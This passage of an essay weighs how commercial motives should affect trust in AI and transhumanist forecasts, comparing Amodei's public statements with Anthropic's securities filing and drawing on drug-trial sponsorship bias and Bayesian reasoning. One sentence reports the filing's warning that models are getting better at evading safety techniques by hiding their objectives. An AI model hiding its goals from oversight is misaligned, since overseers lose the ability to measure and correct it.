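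The practical commitments so far are modest. Anthropic promised not to use a new frontier model to improve its successors for the first 14 days after training it. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and adds that Anthropic is delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He uses six generations of models as an illustration, over which the waits would total only 84 days.

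Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement. Investors may have expected the new policy to cost the company little, or to bring benefits that outweighed the cost, or they may have been reacting to something else. One morning's share price isn't enough to tell which.

### The promise of cures

Amodei's statements about disease give more support to the charge of commercial influence. In the 2024 essay he explained why he usually said little about AI's benefits. Companies that talked about them could come across as propagandists, and he thought it was bad for the soul to spend too much time "talking your book", or promoting something you have a financial stake in. He also disliked AI leaders who spoke like prophets leading their people to salvation.

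In a November 2026 video for investors, released before Anthropic's initial public offering of shares, Amodei predicted that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade, and spoke of "an age of miracles". EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) notes that the 2024 essay had made the timeline conditional on the arrival of powerful AI and had described different goals for each disease. As recently as September, he had written that AI "could" cure most major diseases in five to ten years. His promise therefore became firmer when he was asking people to buy shares.

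That is only one case, and people speak less carefully than they write. In another recent video, he said it might take five, ten or fifteen years and that he didn't know exactly. TechSpot reports that medical experts ruled out complete cures within ten years because long-term trials would take too long.

Torres (2026) responds to the two videos in *Dario Amodei’s “Age of Miracles” Is a Death Trap*. Torres thinks the promise of curing disease is a marketing strategy and that Amodei's real aim is to replace the human condition with a posthuman one. Torres's evidence is a passage in *Machines of Loving Grace* on "biological freedom", in which people control their weight, appearance, reproduction and other biological processes. Torres takes this to be a less strange-sounding name for the Extropians' morphological freedom.

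The two ideas are similar, and Amodei hopes for more than the treatment of illness. He also admitted that he avoided talk of uploaded minds and space exploration because it made people take claims about AI less seriously. But he published the passage on biological freedom in his best-known essay, which suggests he was not hiding a plan. And if people had control over their own bodies, most of them could still remain much as they are. The passage shows that Amodei favours voluntary enhancement, but not that he wants to replace humanity.

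### Which enhancements make money

In *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism*, Thomas is less concerned with individuals' motives. He argues that transhumanism fits the values of advanced capitalism, which treats people as assets to be made more productive. Companies would develop enhancements they could sell, and competition would push people to use them.

Research on ageing offers some support for the charge. For about a decade, a group of American scientists has wanted to test whether metformin, an old diabetes drug, delays the diseases of ageing in around 3,000 people. The drug is cheap and out of patent, so no company stands to make much from a positive result. By 2025 the group had still not raised the roughly $50 million it needed. The company Altos Labs started with about sixty times that amount. Its scientists may well have the better idea, but the difference in funding also reflects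 that a company can own a new treatment but not metformin.

The profit motive helps to explain which enhancements people try to develop and who might get them first. It doesn't make the technology less likely to work. It also helped to spread cochlear implants, so a device isn't necessarily bad for its users just because someone hopes to sell it.

The science journalist Adam Becker makes a more direct attack in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He describes an "ideology of technological salvation" that appeals to Silicon Valley because it reduces every problem to one that technology can solve, justifies the endless growth that technology companies want, and offers a way past all limits, including death. It also allows billionaires to regard getting richer as a service to humanity.

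Becker spends much of the book arguing that the promised futures conflict with what scientists know about physics, biology and computing. The science is the right place to begin, because the ideology would be just as profitable if the promises were true. His objections to space colonies and uploading are stronger than his scepticism about human-level AI, which has become less convincing as AI has progressed since he wrote.

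### Comparing statements made under different rules

Anyone who suspects hype can compare what a company tells the public with what it tells people who can punish it for lying. The comparison works best when both statements cover the same subject and were made at about the same time. If the company is confident in one and doubtful in the other, that is useful evidence. If it leaves a subject out of an official document, it may not have been required to address it.

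Legal risk also depends on the kind of statement someone makes. In 2018 Musk tweeted that he had "funding secured" to take Tesla private. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accused him of misleading investors, and he and Tesla paid $20 million each to settle without admitting wrongdoing. That tweet made a specific claim about the present, whereas nobody has taken him to court for predicting that people will live in symbiosis with AI.

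Neuralink makes a far smaller claim in its entry for its first human trial in the US government's trial registry. The stated purpose is to evaluate the initial safety and function of the implant and the surgical robot in people with tetraplegia (paralysis affecting all four limbs). The entry doesn't mention healthy users or keeping pace with AI. The law forbids false or misleading registry entries, and a separate rule forbids companies from promoting an experimental device as safe or effective while still testing it.

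Musk's statements are consistent with the registry entry. He has long said that Neuralink would treat patients first, and the entry describes one trial rather than the company's hopes. Investors can use the registry to find out what Neuralink is testing, but from Musk's talk of symbiosis they can learn only where he hopes the work will lead. The rules may even encourage grand visions, since they restrict what a company can claim about its existing device but not what its founder can say about one that nobody has built.

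A closer comparison is possible for Anthropic, which published a long securities filing between two of Amodei's essays. According to the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the SEC has not approved the shares or judged whether the document is accurate. The pressure for honesty comes from the courts, since investors can sue if important statements were false or missing. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the document has 335 pages, nearly a third of them about risks. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts about 69,800 words in that part, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing.

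*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes many of the warnings. Anthropic told investors that its models were getting better at evading some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment might decline. It also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident.

| Subject | Amodei in public | Anthropic to investors |
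|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | A 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity | AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" |
| Keeping AI safe | With the right choices, the risks can be made "very small" | Capabilities may advance faster than safety measures |
| AI that improves AI | Companies should pursue it "very carefully, if at all" | Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it, on Mowshowitz's reading |

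Amodei has been at least as alarming about extinction in public as his company was in the filing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, even accuses Anthropic of playing down the danger to investors, because the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. Mills calls the same warnings the wildest in the history of IPOs. Their judgments differ because Mills compares Anthropic with other companies, while Mowshowitz compares the filing with what Anthropic's leaders have said elsewhere.

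The two statements about safety can both be true, because Amodei describes what careful choices could achieve and the company's lawyers describe what could go wrong. The lawyers also have a reason to list every danger they can think of, since investors are more likely to sue over a risk the company left out than over one it listed that never happened. People selling shares have an incentive to sound hopeful, but the lawyers' incentive to sound worried means that the filing isn't simply a more candid version of the essays.

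The statements in the last row are harder to reconcile. In September Amodei warned that AI which improves AI could escape human understanding and control. In October, by Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic told investors that its core business plan was to "close the loop", or have AI build better AI, and that it would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. Amodei could answer that he wants a law because no company can afford to stop alone. That position is coherent, but people who read only his September essay might not realise how much the business depends on the process he describes as dangerous.

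The comparison is also limited because the filing is written for investors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the company says much less about the risks to everyone else. Securities law protects people who buy shares, but patients and displaced workers have no document equivalent to the filing. Investors can also sue over false statements in presentations like the video that promises cures. But Amodei said "I think", and US courts seldom treat a sincere opinion as false merely because it turns out to be wrong.

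### Evidence against the charge

Companies didn't invent these ideas to sell products. Bernal and Good published theirs decades before anyone had a brain implant or an AI model to sell. In the 1990s Extropians argued about uploading on mailing lists, and most of them earned nothing from it. Money can still influence which ideas spread, because an idea that attracts investors also gets laboratories, conferences and press coverage. Brain implant research, for example, was a respectable but small field for decades before Musk made it famous.

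Some founders also stated their beliefs or spent money on them before they could profit from them. Altman predicted in a 2017 blog post that people would merge with machines, more than eight years before Merge Labs launched. In 2018 he paid a $10,000 deposit to join the waiting list of Nectome, a company that hoped to use a fatal process to preserve its customers' brains for future uploading. The deposit was refundable, but someone only pretending to believe in uploading would have had little reason to pay it. Musk reportedly put about $100 million of his own money into Neuralink. But people who invest because they believe then have a financial reason to keep believing, so after a few years even they may not know which motive is stronger.

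AI companies also have real revenue. Belsunces Gonçalves wrote in 2025 that AGI lacked a clear path to profit, but companies have found plenty to sell while pursuing it. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, about 45% more than in the previous quarter. Most customers are buying help with code and office work, so their payments are good evidence that AI is useful but hardly any evidence that it will make people live longer. Anthropic has also told investors that it could eventually earn more than $30 trillion, according to a report that Karpf cites. That is roughly the annual output of the United States and far more than the company's current sales.

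Critics have commercial interests too. Becker has a book to sell, and Torres asks newsletter readers for paid subscriptions. Yann LeCun, who has argued for years that language models can't lead to human-level AI, left Meta to start a company developing a different kind of AI.

Alarm can attract an audience, just as hope can. In the same post about Amodei, Torres suspected that a new AI system for managing air traffic had caused flights to be grounded across the United States that month, but acknowledged that AI might not have been involved. The Associated Press later reported that a network fault was responsible.

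## Deciding how much a speaker's motive should count

The network fault is a good reason to doubt Torres's suspicion about the grounded flights, but Torres's paid newsletter is not, because it has no bearing on what stopped the planes. Similarly, proof that Kurzweil held his forecasts as a faith, or made them to sell supplements, would not change how feasible nanorobots are. Most people would rightly trust his word a little less, though. A motive is evidence of how reliable a speaker is, so it matters only to the extent that a listener is relying on the speaker.

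### Explaining a mistake before finding one

Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for rejecting a claim because of where it came from. *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (2021), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, gives the example of smoking bans. Nazi Germany was the first country to ban smoking in public, and its scientists were among the first to establish that smoking causes cancer. When other Western countries considered bans much later, the tobacco industry publicized the Nazi precedent, although smoke harms the lungs regardless of who discovered it.

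LibreTexts' *Genetic Fallacy* gives an example closer to the charge that transhumanism is a faith. Sigmund Freud would have committed the fallacy if he had dismissed a patient's belief in God because she longed for a powerful father. A critic who dismisses Kurzweil's forecasts because Kurzweil misses his father makes the same mistake.

In 1941 C. S. Lewis coined the word "Bulverism" for the common error of assuming that an opponent is wrong and explaining why they hold their belief, without first refuting it. A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017) retells the story of its imaginary founder, Ezekiel Bulver, who heard his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replied, "Oh, you say that because you are a man," and Bulver concluded that he would never have to refute anyone.

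Lewis's alternative was to check the claim itself. If a man believes he has a large bank balance, someone has to go through his accounts to find out whether this is wishful thinking, because studying his psychology can't settle it. If the total is wrong, his wishes may help explain the mistake.

Anyone can check much of Kurzweil's case without considering his motives. For example, the price of a graphics card was enough to show that his formula for computing power was too optimistic.

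In *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, the philosopher Kevin Klement (2002) explains why a bad motive does little to show that a claim is false. Wishful thinking is an unreliable way to form beliefs, but it would be evidence that a belief is false only if it were "anti-reliable", producing false beliefs much more often than true ones. A magic eight-ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random, is unreliable but not anti-reliable, because it is right half the time.

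A one-half chance of being right is too generous for a dated forecast. Someone who picks a year at random from the next hundred for the end of ageing will almost certainly be wrong. Klement makes a similar exception for an astrologer's very detailed predictions. So if Kurzweil based his date of 2032 only on hope, a listener should expect it to be wrong, but only because almost any particular date would be, including one that a pessimist picked at random.

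### When the speaker's word is the evidence

In C. S. Lewis's example, a man who believes he has a large bank balance can show others his accounts. Speakers often can't or won't share their evidence. Someone outside an AI company can't inspect its unreleased models, and few people can judge a paper on cellular reprogramming. People who can't check a claim themselves have to decide how far to trust those who can.

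People often cite the expectations of the engineers who build AI as evidence that it will defeat disease, since the engineers should know. This argument assumes that the best explanation for the engineers' belief is that it is true. Klement points out that a critic can fairly answer by offering a better explanation, such as wishful thinking or pressure to conform. The engineers' belief then no longer gives much reason to think AI will defeat disease, though the critic hasn't shown that it will fail.

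In *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme*, the philosopher Douglas Walton (2010) lists questions for judging attacks on a speaker's character. The same questions suit charges of bias. How good is the evidence for the charge? Is the speaker's character relevant to the discussion? Does the critic conclude that the claim is false, or only that the speaker's word should carry less weight alongside the other evidence?

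In Walton's example, a parent tells her child that smoking is unhealthy, and the child replies that she smokes. The child is wrong if he means that her argument is worthless, because the medical evidence doesn't depend on her habits, but he may have a point if he means only that he doubts her sincerity. She could still answer that nicotine is addictive, which is another reason not to start. Amodei's warning about AI that improves AI could likewise be correct even though his company is pursuing such AI.

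A critic applying Walton's questions can fairly bring up Kurzweil's interests when he asks people to trust him on the grounds that 86% of his predictions came true, because he marked them himself, but can't fairly use those interests against his equations, which anyone can check. A one-sided argument isn't always a fault, since nobody expects a barrister or a company pitching to investors to put the other side's case. A charge of bias has more force when a speaker claims to be giving a neutral forecast.

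### What sponsorship does to drug trials

Medicine has some of the best measurements of how much money can shift results. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by an international network that assesses medical evidence, combined 75 papers comparing studies sponsored by drug and device makers with studies that had other funding. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the sponsor's product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 out of 100 studies with other funding found that a product worked, about 64 out of 100 sponsored studies would. The evidence on harmful side effects was too weak to show whether sponsorship made a difference.

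The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks, and better at blinding (keeping people from knowing who is getting which treatment). But their conclusions matched their own results less often. The reviewers decided that the usual checks for bias couldn't explain the sponsors' advantage.

Companies might simply choose to test better drugs. To rule this out, the economist Tamar Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, compared trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs against each other but had different funders. Effexor, an antidepressant made by Wyeth, beat Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone paid for, but in only one of the three trials with other funding. Across all the drugs, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its maker sponsored the trial.

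Oostrom concluded that most of this effect arose because trials that went well for the sponsor's drug were more likely to be published. The effect was smaller after 2005, when leading journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance, which makes it harder to hide a disappointing trial.

The effect doesn't appear everywhere. Rufato, Prado and colleagues (2026), in *Sponsorship Bias in Randomised Controlled Trials on Postoperative Pain*, examined 430 trials of painkillers after wisdom tooth surgery and found no statistically significant link between funding and positive results. About 87% of sponsored trials had a significant result, compared with 78% of those that clearly had no sponsor. The difference was in the usual direction but could have been due to chance. More than 40% of the trials didn't disclose their funding.

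*Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found that statins looked more effective in animal studies without industry money, although the industry-sponsored studies reached favourable conclusions more often (95% against 75%). A company may want an accurate answer before it pays for expensive human trials. Knowing that someone has an interest therefore isn't always enough to tell which way it will influence them.

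The 1.27 from drug trials cannot be applied to technology forecasts. Researchers can compare hundreds of finished trials, but the most important forecasts here have no results yet, and no matching set of forecasts from disinterested people exists. Drug companies must also answer to regulators and produce data, while a founder can predict symbiosis with AI without data. The bias in technology forecasts could therefore be larger, though it could be small for a scientist whose career depends on being right.

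The way bias arises in drug research is easier to apply to transhumanist claims. Paradromics chose to quote two sentences that its implant had decoded perfectly, much as a drug company might choose which trials to publish. Kurzweil's bet on 2029 resembles a registered trial, because he and Kapor agreed on the test in advance and neither can quietly drop the result.

### How far an announcement should move a listener

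In *Walton's Argumentation Schemes*, the philosopher Christoph Lumer objects that Walton's approach doesn't systematically lead people to true beliefs. For example, Walton's questions can show that a speaker's word deserves less weight, but not how much less. A listener can use probability theory to work that out by estimating how the speaker would behave.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a treatment to slow human ageing will arrive within ten years. (The numbers here are invented.) A promoter who raises money for longevity companies then announces that one will. He would say this 90% of the time if it were true and 80% of the time if it were false. A cautious scientist, who would badly damage her career by making a false claim, would say it 60% of the time if it were true and only 5% of the time if it were false.

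Out of 1,000 such situations, the treatment is near in 100 and not near in 900.

| | Promoter | Cautious scientist |
|---|---|---|
| Correct announcements | 90 | 60 |
| False announcements | 720 | 45 |
| Chance that an announcement is correct | 90/810 = 11% | 60/105 = 57% |

The promoter moves the listener from 10% to 11%, and the scientist moves the same listener to 57%. Bayes's rule gives the same answer in one line:

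odds after = odds before × (chance of the announcement if true / chance of the announcement if false)

The odds start at 1 to 9. For the promoter, the ratio in brackets is 0.9/0.8 = 1.125, which makes the odds 1 to 8. For the scientist, it is 0.6/0.05 = 12, which makes them 12 to 9.

A sincere believer who takes every laboratory result as a success would make as many false announcements as someone lying for profit, so a listener should treat the two motives the same way. Proof of sincerity, such as Altman's deposit for having his brain preserved, therefore does little to make a forecast more credible.

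In this example the promoter's announcement is nearly worthless as evidence, but it doesn't count against the treatment. It would if he were more likely to make the announcement when it was false than when it was true. That could happen if companies with a real breakthrough kept quiet to protect their patents while companies short of cash made promises. If the chance of his making the announcement were 60% when it was true and 80% when it was false, hearing it would lower the listener's estimate from 10% to about 8%.

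Hearing the same claim from many promoters adds less evidence than it seems to. If ten of them made the announcement independently, the listener's estimate would rise from 11% to 27%. But people who read each other's forecasts and pitch to the same investors aren't independent. If all ten were repeating one source, the estimate should stay at 11%.

Statements that hurt the speaker deserve more weight. When Synchron announced that it had stopped enrolling patients because of a problem with its implant's lead, it had little reason to say so unless the problem was real.

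The hardest number to estimate is how often a speaker would make a false announcement, and the best guide is the speaker's track record. Kurzweil said in 2001 that longevity escape velocity was ten years away, so listeners know that he will say it is near when it isn't. Nobody has comparable evidence against his date for human-level AI, because that date, which he has kept since 1999, hasn't arrived yet. He also has less to lose from a wrong forecast about the Singularity than from some of his others, because he will be 97 in 2045, when he expects it.

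### The same rule for critics

Listeners should weigh critics' motives in the same way. Suppose a writer with a sceptical book to sell would dismiss the ageing treatment 95% of the time if it were not near and 90% of the time if it were. Her dismissal should lower a listener's estimate that the treatment is near only from 10% to about 9.5%. Academics who compete with AI companies for funding and attention may also have a reason to play down the companies' results. As with companies, an admission against a critic's own interests should count for more, such as a long-standing sceptic's concession that a new model works.

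Evidence from people with a motive is still worth considering. In *Why the Cochrane risk of bias tool should not include funding source*, the medical statistician Jonathan Sterne (2013) argues that a conflict of interest is a reason to search harder for unreported results and to check what a company compared its drug with. Other researchers want reviewers to count funding as a source of bias in itself.

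Sterne's main example is the painkiller Vioxx. Its maker, Merck, sponsored a large trial, published in 2000, in which patients taking Vioxx were about five times as likely to have a heart attack as those taking an older drug, naproxen. The published report suggested that the difference arose because naproxen protected the heart. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004 because of its heart risk, after an estimated 80 million people had taken it. Anyone who ignored the trial because Merck paid for it would have missed the warning in its data, so readers needed to look at the numbers while distrusting the explanation.

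If a speaker has published the argument and the data, readers should judge those and use the motive only to decide what to check most carefully. Otherwise, they should discount the claim according to how readily the speaker would have made it whether or not it was true. Many claims about AI need both approaches. OpenAI published its models' prediction scores, so METR could calculate how fast the models were improving, and anyone can check the arithmetic. But OpenAI measured the scores on its own private code and benefits when its progress looks fast, so outsiders should be more cautious about the measurements than about the calculation.
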